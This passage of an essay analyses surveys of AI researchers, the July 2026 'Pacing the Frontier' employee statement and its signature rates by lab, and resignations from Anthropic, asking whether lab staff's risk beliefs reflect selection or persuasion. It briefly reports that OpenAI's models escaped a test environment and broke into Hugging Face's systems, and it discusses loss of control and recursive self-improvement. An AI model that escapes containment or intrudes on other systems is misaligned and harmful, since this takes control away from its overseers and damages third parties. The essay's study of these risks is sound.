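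The same people could produce both results. Suppose every researcher thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of spreading false information widely. They might all name false information as their main worry, in which case none would name existential risk. Grace's respondents answered similarly when asked how much concern various scenarios deserved. For the spread of false information, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme", more than for any other scenario.

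The London team coded the written answers by hand, which adds some uncertainty because a coder has to decide whether "losing control" means human extinction or a company losing control of its chatbot. In remarks reported by Tech Brew (2025), the team also argued that "distance lends enchantment" and that the researchers closest to the technology are less certain about it. The team was comparing researchers with the executives and evangelists who dominate public debate, so the comparison does not show that lab staff are more doubtful than academics.

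General optimism is also a poor measure of what people believe about risk. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 10% of the public. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 Pew survey, in which the figures were 56% and 17%. Experts were more hopeful than the public in both surveys, but the 23-point difference between the two expert samples suggests that results depend on whom researchers count as an expert and how they word the question. Hopeful people can also see serious danger. Among those in Grace's survey who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

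### Who answers and who does not

Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15% took the survey. The low response rate creates a risk of nonresponse bias. For an average, the bias has a simple formula:

bias = share who did not answer × (mean of those who answered − mean of those who did not)

Survey respondents put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 9% on average, but 85% of the people contacted did not answer. If those people would have averaged 7%, the mean for the whole group was 7.3% and the survey overstated it by 1.7 points. If they held the same views as the respondents, the low response rate caused no bias.

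AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains how the team tried to limit and detect this gap, though AI Impacts runs the survey and so has an interest in defending it. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. The team paid participants and sent many reminders. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction.

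The team also looked up details of people who had not replied. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate, and their median estimates for extinction were higher. Correcting for the low response from women would probably lower the estimate of risk slightly, and correcting for the low response from people with Asian degrees would raise it.

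AI Impacts' most informative check tested whether people worried about AI risk had recognized the survey and been especially eager to take it. It looked only at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This makes it unlikely that a motivated minority produced the 5% figure, although these respondents had also chosen to take the survey.

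But an estimate of 5% from someone who has barely considered the subject may not mean much. In an earlier study that Grace and colleagues cite, the public's estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how researchers asked the question. AI researchers are more used to numbers, and those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, but many may have chosen 5% just because it is a familiar small number.

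For comparison, AI Impacts puts the London survey's response rate at 4%. It also says the London team apparently excluded a fifth of completed responses and does not seem to have reported trying to measure nonresponse bias. The 3% figure may still be accurate, but there is less evidence that it represents researchers in general.

Grace's survey also comes closest to comparing risk beliefs by employer. AI Impacts reports that researchers in industry and in academia both gave medians of at least 5%. The two groups could still differ, with one at 5% and the other at 10%, for example. "Industry" also covers every kind of company. Because the survey sampled published authors, it omits the labs' sales, legal and policy staff, as well as researchers whose employers keep their work secret.

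The survey's results from 2022 and 2023 provide a real example of an average that fell while the median stayed the same:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication venues covered | 2 | 6 |
| Answers to this question | 559 | 2,704 |
| Median for extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% |
| Mean for extremely bad outcomes | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| Respondents who finished the survey | 73% | 95% |

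Survey respondents reported less worry in the year after ChatGPT appeared. Grace and colleagues had added four venues, which could have lowered the result by changing the mix of respondents. But the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original venues held very similar opinions to the full sample, so the added venues probably do not explain the fall.

Dropouts might explain part of the five-point fall in the mean from 2022 to 2023. About a quarter of the 2022 respondents quit before the end, compared with a twentieth in 2023. If less worried respondents were more likely to quit in 2022, that year's mean was too high. The two surveys also reached different authors, even at the same venues, because different people publish each year. Without repeated answers from the same researchers, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from people changing their minds.

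### Support for slowing down

More recent evidence suggests that many researchers want slower development. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% chose faster progress. In the London survey, about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it, according to Tech Brew.

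Opinion may well have moved towards caution since 2023, but the three surveys asked different people different questions, and someone who prefers slower progress might still oppose stopping it. The November headline also doesn't show whether company staff agree with academics. That would require a breakdown by employer, the number of people invited and the response rate. The 1,171 staff of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) clearly want the option of slowing down, but a petition does not record the views of people who chose not to sign.

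### The survey that is missing

No public survey seems to have tracked the risk beliefs of staff at named labs over time, including after they leave. The expert panel could do this on a small scale, because it follows people even when they change jobs. But it began with only 20 people at five large companies. If they left at the rate estimated earlier for OpenAI, about 18% a year, around four would leave annually. That is too few for a reliable average, and readers might be able to guess who they were.

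A survey within one lab would not need to be very large. Suppose risk beliefs there have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a researcher wants to measure how the average changes over a year. With separate random samples of 200 people each time, the standard error of the change is 1 point. If the same 200 people answer twice and their two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error drops to about 0.45 points. Surveying the same people twice therefore makes an average within-person change of one point much easier to detect.

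At 18% turnover, about 36 of the 200 would leave during the year. If they all kept answering, the standard error of their average would be about 1.7 points. That would be precise enough to show whether leavers had been 10 points more worried than stayers, as many accounts of the departures from OpenAI imply, but not to detect a gap of one or two points.

Keeping the answers confidential would be harder than doing the statistics. To track each person's answers over time, someone has to record who gave which answers, and employees who fear for their jobs may not trust their employer with that record. An independent organization could keep it and publish only averages. Even then, the most worried staff might decline to take part, and the survey would understate the lab's average level of worry.

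## The July 2026 statement by lab employees

No lab has published a survey of that kind, but in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of rival AI companies signed a joint statement about the speed of AI development. The list of signatories includes each person's employer, so it seems possible to use it to compare how worried employees are at different labs.

### What the signatories asked for

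In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, the signatories write that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. AI systems would then do much of the work of designing and training their successors, and their abilities might grow faster than people could understand or control them. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing this work.

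The employees want the option of slowing down later, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they "don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week before the statement came out, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

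The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organize the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had also helped by shaping the statement's language (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

On the first day, 1,134 people signed the statement (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the total reached 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who also signed, later put it at about 1,337 in his newsletter.

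Many of the signatories were senior. Anthropic's included co-founders Dario Amodei, Clark, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Google's signatories included Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads work on AI safety.

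### Signatures by employer

A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from the first day shows where the 1,134 signatories worked and which of them withheld their names. That evening the AI researcher Andrew Trask divided slightly higher counts by the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*:

| | Signatories | Of whom anonymous | Staff on LinkedIn | Trask's signature rate |
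|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 (24%) | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 (18%) | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 67 (35%) | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 (18%) | not given | not given |
| Others | 18 | 3 (17%) | not given | not given |

Anthropic's rate is about three times OpenAI's and five times Google's. This is what one would expect if worried people had sorted themselves into Anthropic, as the company's origins suggest. But a signature depends on more than agreement:

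signature rate ≈ share of staff who agree × share of those who sign

The formula is exact if nobody signs without agreeing. The second factor covers everything that comes between agreeing and signing, such as whether a person saw the statement, thought it was their business and felt safe putting their name to it. In this invented example, Lab A has a signature rate of 9% and Lab B has a rate of 3%, which could come about in several ways:

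| | Staff who agree | Of those, share who sign | Signature rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Lab B, with less agreement | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Lab B, with less willingness to sign | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Lab B, with more agreement but much less willingness | 60% | 5% | 3% |

In the last row, Lab B has twice as much agreement as Lab A but a third as many signatures. Trask's rates therefore don't show which lab has the larger share of staff who agree. If the signatories were sincere, the rates do show that at least 9.8% of Anthropic's staff and 3.3% of OpenAI's agreed with the request. The true share at either company could be anywhere from that minimum to 100%.

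OpenAI's history shows how much the second factor can matter. In November 2023, 97% of its employees signed the letter demanding Altman's return. They probably agreed with that letter more widely than OpenAI's current staff agree with the July 2026 statement, but they also thought their company's future was at stake that weekend.

### Reasons the rates might differ

Executives can make it easier or harder for employees to sign. Anthropic's staff could see their chief executive's name on the list, and the company had called for a coordinated way to pause AI development in June. OpenAI also endorsed the statement. Google had not responded when CNN asked for comment, and Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a rival position the same day, arguing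 that giving everyone access to powerful AI was the safeguard against control by a few companies and governments (Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026)). A Meta employee's signature may therefore reflect more conviction than an Anthropic employee's.

The companies' official endorsements probably did not prompt most of the signatures. Of the 1,324 people who had signed by August 2, 86% signed by the end of the first day, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports that the companies endorsed the statement after it went live. Staff may still have known their leaders' views before signing.

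The statement may also have reached a larger share of staff at some companies than at others. Before publication, employees passed it around inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and it was also reaching staff at Google DeepMind, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Yang Chen of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Nobody has published how many people at each company saw it. If everyone at Anthropic had seen it but only a third of OpenAI's staff had, that alone would explain the threefold gap.

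A lab's mix of jobs affects its signature rate because researchers are more likely than salespeople to have a view on automated AI research. Recruiters and account executives did sign, but Mowshowitz thought the organizers had concentrated on senior people, and far more than 4% of the best-known names are on the list. If 15% of researchers and 2% of other staff signed at every lab, a lab where 60% of the staff are researchers would have a signature rate of 9.8%, and a lab where 10% are researchers would have a rate of 3.3%. Those rates match Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but the two companies' shares of researchers are unlikely to differ so much. If researchers made up 40% of one lab and 25% of the other, the rates would be 7.2% and 5.3%, a ratio of about 1.4.

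The headcounts are unreliable too, because people who have left a company may still list it on LinkedIn and contractors may name it as their employer. These errors are unlikely to explain the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, since the rates would be equal only if OpenAI had about 3,600 employees, roughly a third of LinkedIn's figure. Google's rate is much less trustworthy. Mowshowitz takes the headcount of 10,219 to be DeepMind's, but the signatories come from all over Google and include a security officer at Google Cloud and many general software engineers. If half the signatories work outside DeepMind, DeepMind's rate is about 1%.

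Fear of reprisal may have kept some people from signing. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026), the organizers let signatories withhold their names from the public but verified their identities, so anonymous signatories still had to trust the organizers. Google's signatories were the most likely to choose anonymity, perhaps because they were more nervous. But Meta's were no more likely to do so than OpenAI's, even though Meta's chief executive had taken the other side. The most nervous people at Meta may not have signed at all, and the anonymous share would not include them.

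Employees seem to have been less afraid to sign the 2026 statement than an earlier open letter. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. The Hill reported that six of the 13 withheld their names, compared with 24% of the signatories in 2026. But the 2024 letter criticized the companies, while two of the largest supported the 2026 statement. One Google employee, Swante Scholz, did criticize their employer by name in 2026, writing that they worried Google was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely.

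None of these explanations is likely to account for a threefold gap alone, but together they easily could. If Anthropic's signing rate were raised 1.4 times relative to OpenAI's by its job mix, 1.5 times because more of its staff saw the statement, and 1.4 times because they felt freer to sign, the combined ratio would be about 2.9, even if staff at both labs were equally likely to agree with the statement. Sorting remains plausible, since Anthropic has from the start recruited people who care about AI risk, but the signature rates add only a little support for it.

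### Whether the worried people had already left

The list is stronger evidence against a different claim, that the people who worried about AI had left OpenAI by the end of 2024. Two years after those departures, at least 330 OpenAI employees asked for a way to slow AI development, and some were frightened. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". David Clyde, who works on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

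Clyde and Nicholas Joseph both work on capabilities. Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, warned that a rapid acceleration in capabilities might be dangerous for society. Their signatures are evidence that concern about AI extends beyond the safety teams. Pachocki and Chen also have far more influence over what OpenAI builds than most of its employees, so average concern could be higher if employees' views were weighted by influence.

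Some of the people who left OpenAI in 2024 signed the statement as employees of other labs, including Jan Leike at Anthropic, John Schulman at Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever at Safe Superintelligence. Their views stayed in the industry. Daniel Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage had left the industry, so they were not eligible to sign a statement by employees of frontier companies. The list of signatories is therefore evidence that worried people still work in the industry, but it can't be used to estimate how many have left.

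The support for the statement surprised Kokotajlo. According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo revised his probabilities for how AI development will go, largely because of that day's news, and became more optimistic that people would choose wisely. Mowshowitz also found the support stronger than expected. Both had followed the labs closely for years and seem to have underestimated how many employees would back such a request.

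However, a company can have many worried employees and still have a low average estimate of the risk. In the earlier invented example of OpenAI in 2023, 30 of 770 employees put the risk at 40% and the rest put it at 8%, for an average of 9.25%. Suppose that in 2026 all 330 signatories put it at 40% and the other 10,143 employees put it at 8%. The company would then have eleven times as many worried employees, but the average would be slightly lower, at 9.0%, because the staff has grown almost fourteenfold.

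The list doesn't record when anyone joined or what they believed at the time, so it can't show whether OpenAI kept its worried staff, hired more worried people or made calm employees worried. Several signatories described changing their minds. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that things were moving much faster than they had thought even a year earlier. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, called the recent pace a shock. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder to find. Selection cannot explain these accounts of people changing their views in response to evidence about the speed of progress. But only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left a comment, and people whose views had changed may have been especially keen to say so.

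### How little a signatory had to believe

Someone could sign the statement without being very worried. Mowshowitz, who supported it, said its wording let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks or believing it was time to slow down. The phrase "emerging risks", for example, could mean today's hacking incidents or human extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the statement was "softpedaling".

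The signatories' comments differ widely about the risk. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, expected good outcomes but thought the chance of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. An anonymous Google employee wanted more time to understand AI "even if the risk is very low". None of the 70 comments gives a probability of catastrophe.

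The signatories also disagree about the remedy. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called their own support "conflicted" because they distrusted governments with such powerful technology. Other employees with the same doubts presumably did not sign, and some of them may be as worried about catastrophe as Carroll.

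Because the companies supported the statement, signing it is even weaker evidence that an employee was worried. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI could have signed out of loyalty, or because rules that bind every lab would also bind their competitors. Huxiu reports that some critics saw the statement as an attempt by the leading companies to change the rules after losing ground.

By September the companies had gone further than the statement. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents involving their models. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). On September 12 the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs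 hit the brakes*, 2026). An employee who signed after that date was agreeing with a position their company had already taken, so later signatures are even weaker evidence of individual beliefs than those from July.

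## A resignation from Anthropic in September 2026

A resignation six weeks after the joint statement drew blunter remarks about risk from lab employees than the statement had. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

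Coxon also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes posts in which he added that executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press but admit their fear in private. If he is right, lab leaders understate their fear in public. Coxon gave no probability, and "could" might mean 1% or 90%.

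Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, so Coxon's departure cannot have changed their average belief about risk by more than 0.02 points, whatever he believed. His resignation matters here as testimony. Huamani (2026), *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Leaving gave him a far larger audience than he had as an employee, so exit strengthened his voice, whereas Hirschman treated the two as alternatives.

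### One witness, two workforces

Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said staff at Anthropic understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they expect any rival to behave less responsibly.

This is one person's impression, and Coxon knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, so he spent nearly all of the three years at OpenAI. Yin John (2026), in the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that he moved because of Anthropic's reputation for taking safety seriously. Someone who chose an employer for that reason may seek out worried colleagues there and remember what they say.

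Coxon did the same kind of work at both companies, so he was probably comparing capabilities staff with capabilities staff. A different mix of jobs is therefore less likely to explain the contrast he drew than it is to explain the gap in signature rates for the July statement. His comparison also fits OpenAI's lower signature rate in July. But Coxon could not tell from four months with Anthropic's staff whether they arrived worried or became worried there.

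He had little to gain financially from praising or attacking Anthropic. Mills reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owns a stake in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His resignation is therefore better evidence of what he expected than of anything Anthropic had already done.

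### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability of that happening within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

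Hubinger's estimate is high compared with those of other experts. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 5% chance of a lesser catastrophe by 2050, even assuming rapid progress. Hubinger's figure is at least twice as high and covers less than half as much time. Nolan compares it with AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which a typical researcher gave a 10% chance of losing control of AI, but that question was not about a single decade.

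Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave a similar number in a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high". In another Palisade video, Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the labs were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Reuters reported on the videos in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

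Others agreed without giving a number. Anna Wang, who had moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know how likely literal extinction was but thought humanity would need luck to avoid every bad outcome. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected these posts under a headline about experts warning of doom, an approach that tends to select people who agree. Employees who thought Coxon was exaggerating had less reason to post, and journalists had less reason to quote them. Several of those who spoke work on safety, so they may be more worried than the average employee of their labs.

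The replies show that what staff say about risk can change faster than what they believe. Publicly expressed concern among Anthropic staff jumped in the second week of September, when almost nobody had joined or left and few people can have revised their estimates overnight. Coxon had made it easier to speak. Marks and Wang both specified that they were writing in a personal capacity.

Some beliefs may have changed too. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI around the same time as Anthropic's founders, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who no longer works for any lab, told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the risk of extinction. Hubinger's number is therefore not limited to Anthropic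 employees.

### Other departures in 2026

Coxon was not the first safety-minded person to leave Anthropic that year. Mrinank Sharma, who had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, left on February 9. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma wrote that the organization faced constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". The letter is hard to classify because Sharma feared a set of connected crises, including AI, and wanted to spend time on poetry. It also praised colleagues' integrity. Anthropic did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR the same year. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left DeepMind in June and later backed Coxon's claim that many researchers think their work could kill everyone.

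Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic at about the same time as Coxon but didn't explain why until November 26. He had joined in October 2024 to do capabilities research and ended up leading a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he wrote that he had left partly because he no longer felt confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better. This doubt is about the company's effect on the risk, so he could hold it and still agree with Hubinger about how large the risk is.

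Zarkesh's account of what happened next is more helpful for separating selection from persuasion. He talked to hundreds of people outside Anthropic over three months, and his reservations grew stronger. Yang Liang (2026), summarizing the letter for the Chinese site DoNews, reports that Zarkesh realized only after leaving how much motivated reasoning had shaped his judgment, because biases are hard to see when intelligent, well-meaning colleagues share them. This supports the idea that colleagues influence one another's beliefs, though the outsiders he met may have influenced him just as much.

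The four people who left Anthropic were too few to change its average by even a tenth of a point, and Zarkesh himself notes that few people leave.

### Whether senior staff worry more

Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote that week, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He gave no figures and did not say whether he meant Anthropic or the whole industry. As a senior safety researcher, he probably hears more from other senior safety researchers than from junior salespeople. Coxon's remark about frightened executives fits Marks's claim, but Coxon did not compare the executives with junior staff.

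If Marks is right, it may be because worried people stay longer, as Hirschman's argument about harms that nobody can escape by leaving would predict. But Anthropic keeps so many of its staff that the effect must be small. Suppose it hires 100 people, of whom 20 put the risk at 30% and 80 put it at 5%, for an average of 10%. By SignalFire's figures, 80 of the 100 will still be there after two years. If all 20 who left were from the unworried group, the average among those who remain would be 11.25%, which is the most that selective retention could raise it in that time.

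Changes in hiring could have a much larger effect. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Early employees also tend to hold senior posts later. Zarkesh calls himself an early employee, although he joined in late 2024, when Anthropic already had nearly 1,000 staff. At least four-fifths of current staff arrived after that. If the earlier group's average risk estimate is 20% and the later group's is 8%, hiring alone creates a 12-point gap between old and new staff.

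Promotion could also favor people who are worried about risk, if Anthropic's leaders advance those who share their outlook. Or senior staff may be more worried because they know more. They see results from unreleased models and how far the safety plans lag behind, and anyone who learned the same things might become as worried.

A survey that recorded each person's rank, joining date and risk belief could help tell these explanations apart. If hiring explains the pattern, an executive recruited last year from a large technology company should be no more worried than a junior colleague who started the same week. If information explains it, people should grow more worried after promotion, and so should outsiders who gain the same access. Dario Amodei promised in September to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access, so there may soon be a few such outsiders.

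Another possibility is that senior people risk less by admitting fear to a colleague, so Marks may have observed who talks about fear rather than who feels it.

Marks's remark still counts against the strongest version of evaporative cooling, in which the complacent always end up in charge, because a single lab whose leaders are its most worried people is a counterexample. But one lab can't show how often the complacent end up in charge elsewhere. The remark also doesn't rule out an effect from departures at Anthropic, since its leadership might have been even more worried if Sharma and Benton had stayed and been promoted.

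### How worried people keep racing

If the people at the top are the most concerned, a lack of concern cannot explain why Anthropic keeps building more powerful models. Marks attributed the industry's behaviour to commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

The second reason can persuade someone who is very worried. Imagine two labs in a race, and an employee who thinks a catastrophe is 12% likely if their own lab leads. The lab has an even chance of leading if it stays in the race, but its presence makes everyone hurry, which adds 3 points to the risk whoever leads. Whether it should stay then depends on how dangerous the rival is:

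| | Rival much less careful | Rival slightly less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the employee's lab leads | 12% | 12% |
| Risk if the rival leads | 20% | 14% |
| Overall risk if the lab quits | 20% | 14% |
| Overall risk if the lab keeps racing | 19% | 16% |

Racing is safer in the first column and more dangerous in the second, and doubling every figure changes neither result. Whether a lab's staff will want to slow down depends on how much worse they think the rival is and how much they think their own work speeds up the race. An observer therefore can't infer it from a high average belief about risk.

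Selection can distort employees' beliefs about how much safer Anthropic is than OpenAI more than it distorts their beliefs about risk. People who think Anthropic is much safer have a strong reason to join it, and people who see little difference have less. Worry alone need not keep someone away, since Carlsmith joined while putting the chance of disaster in double digits. If the average informed person is right about the gap between the labs, a workforce recruited this way will overestimate it. Employees at several labs can each believe that their own lab is the most careful, and most of them must be wrong.

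Zarkesh similarly believes that Anthropic selects for altruistic people, and that their confidence in their own motives makes it easier to justify compromises that keep the company ahead. He came to think that any decision that risked falling behind needed a very strong justification. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026), relaying a Business Insider report, he worries that the company now has a built-in incentive to assume the worst about competitors' intentions. Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. But both men had left, and neither could show that the distrust was mistaken.

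Commercial pressure works differently, because a company's financial losses don't reflect the full harm of a catastrophe. Shareholders lose the same investment whether the company goes bankrupt or the world ends. Suppose racing carries a 5% chance of killing everyone, while going slowly carries a 10% chance of bankruptcy and no other danger. If profits in the good outcomes were equal, an investor who looked only at returns would choose to race, though every employee might prefer to risk bankruptcy. The sums at stake are large. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic committed to as much as $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026.

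Employees who would rather slow down face a coordination problem. Even if 100 engineers all want a pause, the company might give way only if 60 refused to work. The first to refuse would lose a salary and soon be replaced, so all 100 may keep working. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and he probably meant it, but no individual employee is offered that trade. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together in 2023, they reversed the board's decision within days.

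A company can also divide up knowledge so that few people see the whole danger. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Reuters that the company was becoming more siloed before she left and that it was getting harder to influence the technology's direction. Some of the staff in Palisade's videos said labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. All of this can happen without any executive intending it. For example, interviewers who look for "culture fit" may turn away dissenters without asking about extinction.

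Such explanations are easy to overuse. If a study found that a lab neither rejected worried applicants nor pushed out worried employees, a critic could still propose a subtler filter that the study missed. Most employees may also have no settled view about the risk. In a company of several thousand people, many will care more about their pay, colleagues and families than about where the technology is going, and leaders who believe there is a risk of extinction may find it hard to make them care.

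Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, rejects much of the competitive argument. He told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much this is purely a coordination problem, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". Rosenbacke and colleagues agree that each company can slow its own work, but point out that it cannot slow the others and may fall behind without making the world safer.

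### Anthropic's defence and the November statement

Anthropic had not responded to Coxon as a company when The Next Web published *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman agreed. Coxon may have hastened these statements, but OpenAI's leaders had already been issuing warnings just before he resigned. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, attribute the surge in public attention to both his posts and the chief executives' calls to slow down.

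Anthropic justifies staying at the frontier by arguing that it can start a "race to the top". A spokesperson told Nolan in November that the company wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that rivals would compete on safety too. Amodei argues that safety advances at the leading lab eventually spread to other labs.

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group that included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the historian Rutger Bregman and several Nobel laureates signed a statement condemning the company and calling for people to "reject its reckless bid for technological dominance". The signatories object above all to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. In support, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*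 (2026) cites a claim in Anthropic's share prospectus that Claude writes over 90% of its own code, and evidence from METR that Anthropic's automation had nearly doubled the speed of AI development. The Institute also accuses Anthropic of abandoning promises to pause unsafe work and of weakening proposed laws. Its chair, Max Tegmark, calls Anthropic the guiltiest of the AI companies because it warns of extinction while driving the race.

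The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Amodei himself wrote that recursive self-improvement should be pursued "very carefully, if at all". They differ over the figures in the table above. Anthropic's defence holds only if its rivals are much less careful and its own work adds little to the pace. The Institute's evidence is mostly about how much that work adds.

There is some evidence for a race to the top. When Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-level access, Altman committed OpenAI to doing the same. In early December, Amodei also announced measures to slow the development of Anthropic's next model, and Zarkesh counts the company's decision to postpone pretraining as a real investment in safety. But capabilities also spread between companies. Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's advances made OpenAI and Google focus more on self-improving AI, and may have helped Chinese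 developers who train their models on Claude's answers. He also doubts that a company can lead by example once it has alienated the people it hopes to influence.

Outside opinion of Anthropic varies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz says the company's safety culture is relatively strong but still inadequate, and thinks the company can be both the best of the alternatives and not good enough. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

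The dispute may change who works at Anthropic. If worried researchers come to share Adler's friends' opinion, fewer will apply. Three former employees told Nolan that the company had already struggled at times to preserve its safety culture as it grew. The Institute also quotes Hubinger's estimate in its case against Anthropic. Employees who see a colleague's honest answer used against their company may keep their own estimates to themselves, which would leave outsiders with even less information.

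## Selection among bankers, financial advisers and risk managers

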